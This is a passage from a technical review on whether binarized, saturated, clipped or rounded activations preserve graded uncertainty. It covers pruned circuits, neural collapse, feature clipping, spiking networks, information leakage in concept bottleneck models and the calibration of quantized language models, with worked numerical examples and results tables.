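1/(1 + e^(*b* − *s*))

which is a sigmoid centered on *b*. If the sink is 5, a score of 1 for a flat list gives a share of 0.02, and a score of 9 for a nested list gives 0.98. So the network had learned a nearly on/off unit before anyone binarized it.

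Averaging over the text creates a weakness. Suppose the detector outputs 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere:

| List | Opening brackets | Tokens so far | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Nested | 2 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Long nested | 2 | 40 | 0.05 |

A threshold of 0.075 classifies the first two lists correctly but misclassifies the third as flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this error from the circuit and then found it in the unpruned model, which closed long nested lists with a single bracket. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. Unmatched opening brackets in a code comment caused the opposite error, making the sparse model close a flat list with two brackets.

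The depth channel is therefore graded, but its value depends on both depth and length. An overseer who sees only 0.05 can't tell a short flat list from a long nested one. If the overseer also knows that the list has 40 tokens, they can multiply 0.05 by 40 to recover the two brackets. After the layer 4 head applies its soft threshold, both lists produce almost the same output, so correcting for length becomes much harder, or impossible if the output is rounded.

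This circuit also contains the nesting counter, which has three meaningful values. A single threshold can separate lists from other text, or nested lists from everything else, but not both. The task compares only flat and nested lists, so a threshold between those two would leave the loss unchanged while giving flat lists the same value as text outside any list. A circuit can pass the binarization test even though one of its nodes has lost a distinction it used to make.

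Other nodes have no natural cutoff between on and off. Some attention channels grow steadily through the text, which makes the model attend more to recent tokens. With two values, such a channel could only distinguish early tokens from late ones. In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) built a transformer for discrete computation, used annealed sampling to push it toward definite choices, and then extracted readable programs from it. Some of their tasks still involve continuous values at intermediate steps.

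### Pruned circuits with the wrong confidence

The calibration problem that Gao and colleagues report comes from pruning. To find a circuit, they gave every node a mask that either kept the node or froze it at its average. They trained the masks with a straight-through estimator and searched for the number of nodes that just reached the target loss. The resulting circuits were often "quite uncalibrated", so they fitted a scale and shift to the final logits.

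These masks are on/off, but they are the same for every prompt and token, and the nodes that remain in the circuit keep their continuous activations. The miscalibration is therefore not evidence of what happens when the activations themselves become two-valued.

Pruning can easily change confidence without changing the answer. If the correct continuation's logit is 3 higher than the alternative's, its probability is 95 percent. If pruning removes a node that amplifies this difference, and the difference falls to 1, the probability drops to 73 percent. Multiplying the logits by 3 restores the original probability.

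The bracket circuit behaved similarly. Removing the model's last MLP raised the loss, but scaling up the channel that fed it made the MLP unnecessary. Attention in layer 3 also mostly amplified the depth signal from layer 2. Removing its contribution raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.004 per token, while replacing it with a linear function of layer 2's output raised the loss by only 0.0007.

So in that circuit, much of the damage was misreported evidence, which a scale and a shift could correct. They can't restore evidence that a deleted node supplied for only some prompts, because they treat all prompts alike. Gao and colleagues say it is unclear whether the correction is justified in general, and they warn that rescaling nodes can hide cases where one node carries several concepts.

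### Compressed features are harder to recalibrate

Image classifiers often become more discrete when training continues after they have learned to label every training image correctly. The last layer's features for each class shrink toward a single point, an effect called neural collapse. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) distinguishes this from feature collapse, in which different inputs produce identical features. Features that have only moved close together may still be distinguishable.

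Much of this research predates 2025 and uses small image networks, so it is better read as history than as a guide to current language models. In *Calibration Bottleneck*, Wang and Zhang (2024) studied how well networks can be recalibrated after training, which they call calibratability. They recalibrated with temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's logits by one number chosen on held-out examples. They varied weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small, in networks that sort small photographs into 100 classes.

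As weight decay increased, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the raw outputs first fell and then rose, but ECE after temperature scaling kept rising. A developer who chose the setting with the best raw calibration could therefore end up with a worse monitor than one who used less weight decay and recalibrated afterward.

To locate the problem, Wang and Zhang trained a new linear classifier on the features of each layer and recalibrated it. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell through the lower layers and rose again near the top. In ResNet-18, a standard image network, the classifier on layer 17 was only 0.14 percentage points more accurate than the one on layer 15, but its calibration was much worse. Wang and Zhang also trained decoders to rebuild the input from each layer. Reconstruction became suddenly harder in the same top layers, especially with strong weight decay, which suggests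 that those layers discard information. The link to calibration is a correlation, but it led them to try freezing the network in stages from the top down, so that the top layers trained for less time, and this improved calibration.

Their results for one of two network designs, all after temperature scaling, are as follows:

| Training on 100 classes | ECE | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
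| Standard | 0.026 | 0.99 | 73.8% |
| Weight decay | 0.046 | 0.92 | 77.3% |
| Top layers frozen in stages | 0.009 | 0.86 | 75.5% |

Unlike ECE, log loss also reflects resolution, or how well the network separates cases. Weight decay made ECE worse but improved log loss, so the gain in resolution outweighed the loss in calibration. The same happened on a ten-class version of the task. On two other datasets, both measures got worse. Compression therefore doesn't always leave an overseer with less evidence overall.

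A high ECE after temperature scaling also doesn't establish that any graded uncertainty was erased. With enough labeled data, a flexible remapping of confidence scores could bring ECE close to zero even for a network that had lost most of its gradation. Wang and Zhang found miscalibration too complicated for a single temperature to correct. One possible cause is that collapse is stronger on training images than on new ones. A classifier trained on tightly packed features has few borderline cases from which to learn how confident to be about them.

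### What remains inside a collapsed class

Collapsed features can retain a surprising amount of detail. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, into five pairs, giving airplanes and dogs one label, for example, and cats and ships another. They then trained ResNet-18 on the five labels until its features formed five tight clusters, as neural collapse predicts.

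Each cluster contained two smaller ones. Yang and colleagues reduced the features to two dimensions and used a clustering algorithm to split each cluster in two, without showing it the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on these reconstructed classes. It identified the ten original classes in new images with 93 percent accuracy, nearly as well as a network trained on all ten labels. The clusters had no class labels, so they tried every matching between clusters and classes and reported the best one. The smaller clusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the training data.

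The network had kept a distinction that its training labels did not require. This fits a proof in the same paper that, in a simple network with one hidden layer, groups with different inputs can stay separate even when they are trained with the same label.

The structure was less clear when the merged classes were similar. In a network trained on 20 natural categories, bicycles mixed with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, though both pairs remained distinct from less similar members of their categories. Yang and colleagues also didn't find the effect in VGG, an older network design. The 93 percent result is evidence that fine detail survives, but it isn't evidence that confidence does, because telling cats from ships is different from estimating the chance that an answer is wrong.

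Such small differences are also easily lost. Suppose one unit is near 9.99 for cats, 10.01 for ships and 0 for everything else. A new classifier given the exact values can separate cats from ships, but a threshold at 5 merges them. Storing the unit in bfloat16 also merges them, because bfloat16 values near 10 are about 0.06 apart. Values of 9.9 and 10.1 would stay distinct in bfloat16, but the threshold would still merge them.

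### Discarding large values can improve calibration

Features can also contain information that makes a network's confidence less accurate. In *Feature Clipping for Uncertainty Calibration*, Tao, Dong and Xu (2025) took images that a network classified with more than 95 percent confidence and compared the ones it got wrong with the ones it got right. About 30 percent of the last layer's units had clearly larger activations, on average, for the wrong ones. Tao and colleagues therefore capped every unit at a value *c*, replacing *x* with min(*x*, *c*) for units that are never negative, and chose the *c* that gave the lowest log loss on held-out images.

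Capping a unit saturates it on purpose. Every activation above *c* becomes identical, which erases differences within that unit, yet ECE usually fell:

| Network and dataset | Original ECE | Temperature scaling | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.043 | 0.014 | 0.011 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.175 | 0.057 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.067 | 0.017 | 0.031 |
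| Vision transformer, ImageNet | 0.052 | 0.057 | 0.050 |

Accuracy barely changed where Tao and colleagues compared it. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, for example, it went from 95.05 to 94.93 percent.

Clipping can change which of two answers has the higher confidence, which temperature scaling can't do. Suppose a network adds up its features to get the log-odds of its answer. A correct answer rests on ten features of 0.2 each, for a total of 2 and a confidence of 88 percent. A wrong answer rests on two features of 1.5 each, for a total of 3 and a confidence of 95 percent. Capping each feature at 0.25 leaves the correct answer at 88 percent and lowers the wrong one to 62 percent. Temperature scaling would divide both totals by the same number, which could lower both confidences but would leave the wrong answer with the higher one.

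Clipping helped the vision transformer, which has the same basic architecture as a language model, only slightly. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the transformer's lack of extreme confidence. On 50,000 test images, it made no predictions with more than 99 percent confidence, while ResNet-50 made 3,226. Clipping also did little on CIFAR-10 for networks whose training had already discouraged overconfidence, but it often helped such networks on CIFAR-100. For example, it reduced the ECE of a DenseNet-121 trained on softened labels from 0.129 to 0.031.

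Clipping activations at a tiny cap *c* nearly binarizes them, because almost every active unit then has the value *c*. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the best cap was 0.23. A cap of 0.15 left accuracy about the same but raised ECE above 0.25. Tao and colleagues believe that the network became underconfident, which makes sense because smaller features produce smaller logits. In that case the network is misreporting its confidence, and scaling the logits back up might fix much of the error. The high ECE therefore doesn't measure how much graded evidence a cap of 0.15 erases.

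### How all three results can hold

The three experiments changed and measured different things. Wang and Zhang tested how well a simple correction can fix a classifier's probabilities. Yang and colleagues trained a new classifier to look for differences that the original one did not use. Tao and colleagues changed the features but kept the original classifier.

All three effects could occur in one network. Suppose the last layer has two features and the classifier uses only the first to decide whether an image belongs to the "cat or ship" group. For most images in the group, the first feature is near 5, while the second is 0.1 for cats and −0.1 for ships:

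- Nearly all these images get the same confidence, so recalibrating the output can't separate the doubtful ones from the clear ones.
- A new classifier can still tell cats from ships by using the second feature.
- If some misclassified images have a first feature of 15, capping it at 5 removes their excess confidence and leaves the second feature alone.

An on/off version of the first feature would also remove the excess confidence. The second feature would still separate cats from ships perfectly if its threshold were 0, but would merge them if it were 0.5. Binarization could improve the calibration of a network's answers while destroying evidence that a probe could have used, or do the reverse.

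The shape of a network's features is a poor substitute for measuring its calibration. *CÆNL* (2026) adds a training term based on neural collapse and reports calibration separately from how tightly the features cluster, because such a term can change both accuracy and confidence.

### Calibration with binary activations

Few experiments directly measure how on/off units affect graded uncertainty, partly because research on one-bit networks has focused on accuracy. *Binary Neural Networks* (2020), a survey, lists a small network that scored 91.7 percent on CIFAR-10 with one-bit weights and 89.9 percent when a related method made the activations one-bit as well. The survey concludes that the loss from binarizing activations is usually the more important problem. Falkena, Jamali-Rad and van Gemert (2023), in *LAB*, argue that the usual threshold at zero limits the information that reaches later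 layers, and they replace it with one the network learns. Neither the accuracy gap nor the new threshold shows how one-bit activations affect confidence.

Spiking networks offer a closer test. Their units output 0 or 1, but usually over many time steps. *Spiking Neural Networks for CT-Based Liver Lesion Presence Classification* (Rudnicka, Szczepanski and Pregowska, 2025) uses units that keep a running total. At each step, a unit keeps 95 percent of its total and adds the new input. If the result exceeds 1, the unit fires and its total resets to zero. With a constant input of 0.3, the total goes from 0.30 to 0.59, 0.86 and 1.11, so the unit fires on every fourth step. With an input of 0.6, it fires on every second step. Each output is a single bit, but the firing rate is graded. Constant inputs of 0.05 or less never make the unit fire, so its output doesn't distinguish among them.

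Rudnicka and colleagues compared spiking networks with an ordinary network that had the same layers but used rectifiers. The task was to detect liver lesions in CT scans. The ordinary network had the best log loss on one dataset, while a spiking network had the best log loss and the best ECE on the other. On/off activations are therefore compatible with good calibration, at least when a network can add up spikes over time and across an image. The comparison can't settle which design is better calibrated, because the main dataset had only 131 scans. Each test group had about 26 patients, and an ECE from so few cases is very noisy.

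*Spiking Graph Predictive Coding for Reliable OOD Generalization* (2026) reports a more favorable result for networks that classify graph data. Removing the spiking units from its design lowered accuracy and worsened both ECE and the Brier score. The design also feeds prediction errors back through the network, and removing that feedback hurt calibration too. The rest of the system is built around spikes, so an ordinary network might do worse simply because it doesn't fit. Some spiking networks fire at random, and *Stochastic Spiking Neuron Based SNN Can be Inherently Bayesian* (2026) runs one repeatedly to estimate uncertainty.

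*Training of Spiking Neural Networks with Expectation-Propagation* (2025) compares hard-threshold and sigmoid outputs in one-layer networks that recognize handwritten digits in a single step, so timing doesn't affect the comparison. With 10,000 training images and continuous weights, the hard-threshold network was 86 percent accurate on new images and the sigmoid network 87 percent, but their losses were 0.12 and 0.09. With 1,000 images, both had a loss of 0.12. A hard-threshold network trained by a more conventional method also reached 0.09 with the larger training set, so the gap in loss may have come from the training method rather than the threshold.

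## Hard and soft concepts in models built to be readable

With feature dictionaries and ordinary networks, researchers have to work out what a unit represents before they can ask whether its strength means confidence. With concept bottleneck models, developers decide what each unit should represent before training. They choose a list of concepts, such as "black wings", and train one unit to detect each. The rest of the model then makes its decision from those units alone. Since the training data includes labels for the concepts, researchers can check whether a value of 0.7 for "black wings" means a 70 percent chance of black wings.

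In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tried this on knee x-rays and bird photographs. Their x-ray model estimates 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and uses them to grade arthritis. Their bird model uses 112 concepts to choose among 200 species. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artifact, she can correct that concept (an "intervention") and the model will update its grade.

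The two parts can be trained in three ways. In independent training, the second part learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the first part's finished predictions. In joint training, both parts learn together, so training for a correct final answer also shapes the concept values. On the bird task, the joint model misidentified 20 percent of the photographs, compared with 24 percent for the other two and 17.5 percent for an ordinary network.

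The second part of the model receives soft concepts as probabilities and hard concepts as 0 or 1. Some hard models threshold each probability. Others draw many sets of zeros and ones according to the probabilities, make a prediction from each set and average the predictions. Results from these sampling models are weak evidence about what thresholding would lose, because the probabilities still influence the final answer.

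### When 0.6 and 0.7 are a code

The best argument for hard concepts is that a soft value may encode other information instead of uncertainty about its concept. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) give the example of a model that makes "fur" slightly more likely than "tail" when it recognizes a cat, and does the reverse for a dog. The part of the model that predicts the label from the concepts can then tell cats from dogs by comparing two concepts that both animals share. This leakage resembles the worry that sparse autoencoders carry hidden information in feature strengths.

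Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as

I(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = H(*y* | *c*) − H(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

where *y* is the final label, *c* the true concepts, *ĉ* the model's concept values, and H the remaining uncertainty in bits. It measures how much the model's values reveal about the label to someone who already knows the true concepts.

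Suppose half the animals in a dataset are cats, half are dogs, and all of them have fur and a tail. The true concepts leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the species. A model could use this code:

| Animal | Fur | Tail | Threshold at 0.5 | Threshold at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Dog | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

The soft values identify the species every time, so they leak the full bit of information about it. An overseer who sent the least certain cases of fur to a reviewer would send only dogs. A threshold at 0.5 removes the species information, but a threshold at 0.65 preserves all of it.

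Checking calibration would expose this code, because fur is always present and both values should be 1. But calibrated values can leak information too. Suppose 70 percent of cats and 60 percent of dogs have fur, 60 percent of cats and 70 percent of dogs have tails, and the two features vary independently within each species. If the model recognizes the species but can't make out either feature, its best estimates are 0.7 for fur and 0.6 for a tail when the animal is a cat, and the reverse when it is a dog. These estimates are perfectly calibrated, yet the leakage is still 0.98 bits.

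### Concepts that should be useless

*Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) isolates leakage using a dataset in which the concept carries no information about the label. The points form four clusters on a plane, and the concept is roughly whether a point lies in the upper or lower half. Each half contains one cluster with label 0 and one with label 1, so predicting the label from the concept alone is no better than guessing.

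However, the clusters lie at different distances from the dividing line. From bottom to top, their centers are at heights −2, −1, 1 and 2, and their labels are 0, 1, 0 and 1. If the concept unit were a sigmoid of twice the height, its values at the centers would be 0.02, 0.12, 0.88 and 0.98. The concept is clearly present at both 0.88 and 0.98, but the first value corresponds to label 0 and the second to label 1.

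Lockhart and colleagues predicted each label from the three training examples with the most similar concept values. Average accuracy was 86 percent with soft values and 49.5 percent with hard values, so thresholding removed essentially all of the false advantage.

A concept unit can carry information unrelated to its concept even when it isn't trained to do so. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) explain in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that a concept probability depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "present" and "absent", so it inevitably carries some information about where the input is. They trained a model to recognize handwritten fours and fives, using data that contained neither digit, and then trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using only those two concept values. The second network was 69 percent accurate,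 although the true concept values were always 0 and would have allowed only guessing. Because the data contained no fours or fives, none of the variation in the model's concept values reflected whether one was present.

Joint training can make this worse. In another of their experiments, the label is positive if at least two of three independent numbers are positive, but the model has concepts for only two of the numbers. Predicting the label from the true values of those two concepts gives an AUROC of 0.875. The jointly trained soft model reached 0.999, and each of its two concept values predicted the sign of the third number with an AUROC of about 0.75.

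Hard concepts can leak information too. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced meaningful concepts with random divisions of the input space and found that a modest number of hard values could predict whether a digit was even. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) likewise notes that irrelevant hard concepts can carry unintended information. Although a threshold limits each unit to one bit, a hundred units together can still encode detailed information.

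### Averaging votes instead of scores

Thresholding also discards real doubt. Lockhart and colleagues made a second dataset in which every point labeled 0 comes from a region where the two concept classes overlap, so nobody could determine its concept, while points labeled 1 have a clear concept. Doubt about the concept is therefore the best clue to the label. Soft concept values gave 99.7 percent accuracy, compared with 52 percent for hard ones.

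Their compromise uses Monte Carlo dropout. Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, and leaving it on afterward makes repeated runs on the same input give slightly different answers. They thresholded the concept value to on or off in each run, then averaged the results across runs.

Suppose five runs give one case values of 0.86, 0.90, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.85, and another case values of 0.97, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.98. Averaging the scores gives 0.88 and 0.98, which preserves any code based on distance from the boundary. If each run votes first, both cases get five votes out of five and the difference is lost. A doubtful case with values of 0.40, 0.60, 0.55, 0.30 and 0.70 gets three votes, so the uncertainty still shows.

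Their results for label accuracy were as follows:

| Dataset | Soft | Soft, averaged | Hard | Hard, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative concept | 86% | 84% | 49.5% | 50% |
| Concept always absent | 98% | 98% | 47% | 49% |
| Doubt reveals the label | 99.7% | 99% | 52% | 95% |
| Slight overlap between concept classes | 99.5% | 99.8% | 49% | 59.5% |
| Odd or even digits, two digits missing | 67% | 65% | 50.5% | 50% |

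Averaged votes worked as Lockhart and colleagues intended in the first three rows but recovered very little in the fourth. One likely reason is that most points in that dataset are far enough from the boundary for nearly all runs to agree. The high soft score there reflects leakage as well as doubt, so the 40-point gap doesn't measure how much real doubt the votes missed.

The share of votes also may not match the probability that the concept is present. It measures how much dropout disturbs the answer, so a concept that gets three votes out of five may not be present in 60% of such cases. Lockhart and colleagues tested only label accuracy, so the calibration of the votes is unknown.

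### Doubt can count as leakage

The dataset in which doubt reveals the label has high leakage by the formula above. Its soft values add information about the label that the true concepts lack, even though this information is doubt about the concept. The formula can't distinguish this doubt from the cat-and-dog code.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo use decision trees to find out what the extra information is. They train a tree on true hard concepts, and where it can't separate the cases any further, they split them again using the soft values of concepts already used on that path. The reduction in uncertainty estimates the leakage. If a group is half one species and half another, and a soft value splits it into two equal groups that are each 90 percent one species, the estimate is 0.53 bits. Because the method picks the best split, some of the reduction can be due to chance, especially in small groups.

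In one case, the hard tree couldn't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers, but the soft tree could because the model was less than 70 percent confident that red-bellied woodpeckers had a solid breast pattern. After looking at the photographs, Ragkousis and Parbhoo suggest that orange marks on many red-bellied woodpeckers made the pattern look less solid. This counts as leakage, but the confidence value still seems to track its named concept.

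Other values were harder to trust. In a model that predicted survival in intensive care, one rule raised the predicted chance of survival when the model was over 90 percent confident that a patient's kidneys were in severe condition. Ragkousis and Parbhoo had calibrated the concept probabilities beforehand, and they attribute the rule to noisy concept labels. Chance may also have contributed, because the rule appeared when they allowed groups as small as 30 patients but not when the minimum was 50.

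The formula can also miss leakage. If the true concepts contain all the input's information about the label, no function of the input can add more, so the formula gives zero leakage. Yet Havasi and colleagues judged their bird concepts complete in this sense and still found a jointly trained soft model that identified 82.1 percent of the birds while getting all 112 concepts right in only 0.1 percent of photographs. Its concept values clearly served some purpose other than representing the concepts accurately. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes definitions that apply to one concept at a time. Under these definitions, a concept leaks if its predicted value reveals more about the label, or about another concept, than its true value does. They can detect leakage that the first formula misses.

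### The cost in accuracy

Havasi and colleagues compared soft and hard models on the bird photographs and on hospital records, where the label was a score that warns of a patient's deterioration. Their hard models used the sampling method, with 200 sets of zeros and ones per prediction:

| Model | Birds, all concepts right | Birds, species right | Hospital, score right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% | 45.9% |
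| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% | 47.6% |
| Soft, joint, strong emphasis on concepts | 47.7% | 75.4% | 48.0% |
| Soft, joint, weak emphasis on concepts | 0.1% | 82.1% | 47.9% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% | 46.6% |
| Hard, with linked concepts | 81.4% | 81.7% | 48.5% |

The linked model predicts concepts one after another, using earlier predictions to make later ones, so it can learn that fur and scales don't occur together. It nearly matched the best soft model on the bird data and beat every soft model on the hospital data. So some of the accuracy that soft values provide may come from relationships among concepts, which a hard model can learn another way.

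The bird results don't prove that hard concepts are more accurate, though. An independently trained soft model learns its concepts without the species labels, as the hard model does, so leakage can't explain the gap between 48.1 and 68.0 percent. The hard model also trained for 150 passes through the data instead of 60 and had a more flexible second part.

When a list of concepts is incomplete, hard values can reduce accuracy much more. Ragkousis and Parbhoo kept only 45 of the 112 bird concepts and found that a decision tree identified 46.5 percent of the birds with hard values and 55.6 percent with soft ones. Their mixed tree, which used soft values only where the hard tree had run out of useful splits, reached 47.4 percent. In intensive care, accuracy fell only from 83.1 percent with soft values to 81.7 percent with hard ones. The advantage of soft values on birds may come mostly from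 real doubt or mostly from leakage, and we can't tell which from accuracy.

In newer results, Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, measured calibration separately from accuracy:

| Dataset | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, hard | Concept ECE, soft | Concept ECE, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 67.5% | 67.3% | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-10 | 69.6% | 68.8% | 0.050 | 0.052 |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.3% | 38.0% | 0.042 | 0.042 |

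Soft concepts were slightly more accurate on all three datasets, though the difference on birds is within the variation between runs. The Brier scores for the concepts were almost identical. But Park's hard models also average over possible sets of zeros and ones, and the calibration figures describe the concept probabilities those sets come from. So the comparison shows that training the second part on hard concepts hardly changes the calibration of the first part, but not that an overseer who received only zeros and ones would lose little.

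Park's own model groups images into hidden classes with typical combinations of concepts, such as black wings with a black body. Although it also passes hard concepts to the next stage, it raised bird classification accuracy to 72.4 percent and cut the concept ECE to 0.011. On this task, modeling how concepts go together mattered far more than the choice between soft and hard values.

### Knowing which concepts to correct

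Interventions are one of the main reasons to use these models, but leakage can make interventions harmful. In the cat-and-dog code, correcting "fur" from 0.7 to 1 makes the concept accurate but damages the signal that identifies a cat. Havasi and colleagues found that as people supplied true concept values, soft models became less accurate if their training had been sequential or joint, while hard models and independently trained soft models became more accurate. Soft values therefore still allow useful corrections, provided the second part is trained on true concepts so that it can't learn a code.

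A person also needs to know which concepts to check first, and zeros and ones don't show which are uncertain. Some evidence suggests that measures of a model's uncertainty can help. *Tell Me How Sure You Are* (2026) describes an earlier design in which each concept has an explicit measure of uncertainty. This measure rose when the relevant part of an image was hidden, and higher uncertainty went with lower accuracy. Interventions were more effective when people used the measure to choose concepts. In an experiment from *ReCBM* (2026), researchers flipped some predictions so that the model had low uncertainty about wrong concepts and high uncertainty about right ones. Correcting only the uncertainties, while leaving the wrong concept values in place, improved both concept and task performance. The researchers used the true labels to make those corrections, so the experiment shows that accurate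 uncertainty is useful, but not that a model supplies it by itself.

Even a well-calibrated probability may leave out what an overseer needs to know. A value of 0.5 could mean that the photograph is ambiguous or that the model hasn't learned the concept properly. A single probability combines these two kinds of uncertainty, and an on/off value removes both. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, estimate them separately. Estimated ambiguity closely tracked disagreement among the people who labeled the data, and uncertainty from poor learning was associated with prediction errors. They propose sending ambiguous cases to a person and collecting more data for poorly learned ones.

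### Removing leakage without a threshold

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, add a training penalty that pulls each concept's internal value toward 3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent. This looks like another way of forcing units toward two values, but the penalty is a squared distance, which has a different effect when the input is ambiguous. If there is an 80 percent chance that the concept is present, the expected penalty for a value *z* is proportional to

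0.8(*z* − 3)² + 0.2(*z* + 3)²

and is smallest at *z* = 1.8. In general, the best value is 3(2*p* − 1), where *p* is the probability of the concept. By itself, then, the penalty favors a graded value that expresses doubt about the concept and nothing else. The rest of the training objective also rewards correct labels, so it can pull the value away from this ideal.

Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by withholding some facts about each image and calculating what share of the uncertainty about those facts was removed by the model's internal values, beyond what the true concepts already revealed. On bird images, the strictest penalty lowered this share from 3.8 to 2.4 percent, but species accuracy fell from 77.6 to 73.5 percent. A mild penalty lowered it to 3.4 percent with no loss of accuracy. On MPI3D, a set of object images, the strictest penalty cut leakage about facts relevant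 to the label from 28.1 percent to zero, but accuracy at identifying the object's shape fell from 99.9 to 24.9 percent because the concepts didn't contain enough information about it.

The hard model with linked concepts had similarly low accuracy on MPI3D, 24.2 percent, but its continuous internal values, measured before they become zeros and ones, still had 28.2 percent leakage. Hard concepts kept the leaked information out of the model's second part but didn't remove it from the first. An overseer who reads the earlier values to recover the confidence lost in the zeros and ones could therefore recover the leaked information too.

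Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage is often necessary because real lists of concepts are rarely complete. With only 22 bird concepts, a model that let other information through identified 73.3 percent of the birds, compared with 47.6 percent for one designed to prevent leakage. The two ranked concepts about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.939. But the leaky model also had 500 unlabeled units, so much of the added information could bypass the named concepts. This suggests that extra units could let concept values stay graded without having to carry everything the list omits. However, nobody can read those units as concepts, and AUROC doesn't show whether the named ones are calibrated.

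### Two separate tests

A graded concept value helps an overseer if it tracks the named concept. Researchers can test this by holding the final label fixed and checking whether the value is higher when the concept is present. In the calibrated cat-and-dog example, every cat gets 0.7 for fur, whether it has fur or not. The ECE is zero, but the AUROC within each species is 0.5 because the value doesn't depend on the individual animal's fur. Recalibration could fix a different model that ranks individual animals correctly but gives them probabilities that are much too high.

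The usual version of the popular bird dataset can't support the first test. Koh and colleagues used majority vote to give every member of a species the same concept labels, so a crow with its wings hidden is still labeled "black wings". Havasi and colleagues did the same, as did Ragkousis and Parbhoo. A good concept ECE on such data may mean only that the model's confidence about the species is well calibrated. The knee x-rays have separate concept labels for each image, so researchers could run both tests on them.

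## Measurements on low-precision language models

Researchers mostly did not measure calibration in the experiments on on/off features and circuits. It has been measured much more often in language models with rounded weights, which developers routinely deploy. Rounding and binarization both make numbers coarser, but they act on different numbers, so results for one are only limited evidence about the other.

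### What rounding changes

The simplest method moves each weight to the nearest of a set of evenly spaced levels. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, split a model's weights into groups of 64 and set the spacing in each group to

max|*w*| / (2^(*b* − 1) − 1)

where max|*w*| is the size of the largest weight in the group and *b* is the number of bits. If the largest weight is 0.7, the levels are 0.1 apart at 4 bits and about 0.23 apart at 3 bits. A weight of 0.32 becomes 0.30 at 4 bits and 0.23 at 3 bits, while a weight of 0.09 becomes 0.10 and 0. For the smaller of their two models, the errors were as follows:

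| Bits | Levels | Typical error, relative to a typical weight | Weights rounded to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 63 | 2.5% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 15 | 11% | 15.8% |
| 3 | 7 | 26% | 35.3% |

Rounding a model's weights doesn't by itself saturate or binarize its units. Each unit adds up thousands of weighted inputs. Rounding makes each product slightly wrong, but the total can still take almost any value, and in most of these studies the model computes it with 16 bits.

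In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) tested whether rounding makes neurons "dead", meaning that their output stays at or very near zero for every input in a dataset. In the first block of OPT-6.7B, 23.35 percent of neurons were dead at 16 bits and 23.43 percent at 4 bits. The figure for Phi-2 was about 21.5 percent at every precision, and the Llama, Qwen and Mistral models had almost no dead neurons at any precision. These counts exclude neurons that are near zero for most inputs but not all, and neurons stuck at a high value, but they show no sign that rounding drives neurons to extremes.

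Good calibration at 4 bits is therefore only weak evidence that on/off units would preserve confidence. Bad calibration is also weak evidence that they wouldn't, because errors in the weights, rather than coarseness, may cause the harm. Khan and colleagues tested this by replacing the 4-bit rounding errors with random noise of the same power. The noise gave a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than rounding in their larger model (0.319 against 0.284) but a lower one in the smaller model (0.224 against 0.332). Weight errors can evidently damage calibration even without added coarseness.

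### From eight bits to five

Khan and colleagues tested two small Qwen models, with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. They showed each question with its options in eight different orders and took the highest probability among the letters A to D as the model's confidence. The AUROC measures how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones:

| Model | Bits | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE | AUROC |
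|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16 | 49.4% | 67.6% | 0.182 | 0.687 |
| 0.6B | 8 | 48.7% | 67.0% | 0.183 | 0.683 |
| 0.6B | 6 | 51.2% | 67.9% | 0.167 | 0.686 |
| 0.6B | 4 | 35.1% | 68.3% | 0.332 | 0.560 |
| 0.6B | 3 | 25.4% | 76.7% | 0.514 | 0.499 |
| 1.7B | 16 | 67.4% | 91.4% | 0.240 | 0.777 |
| 1.7B | 8 | 67.0% | 91.0% | 0.240 | 0.778 |
| 1.7B | 6 | 68.3% | 92.6% | 0.242 | 0.782 |
| 1.7B | 4 | 61.8% | 90.2% | 0.284 | 0.750 |
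| 1.7B | 3 | 26.6% | 61.7% | 0.351 | 0.495 |

At 8 and 6 bits, almost nothing changed. ECE moved by at most 0.015 and AUROC by at most 0.005.

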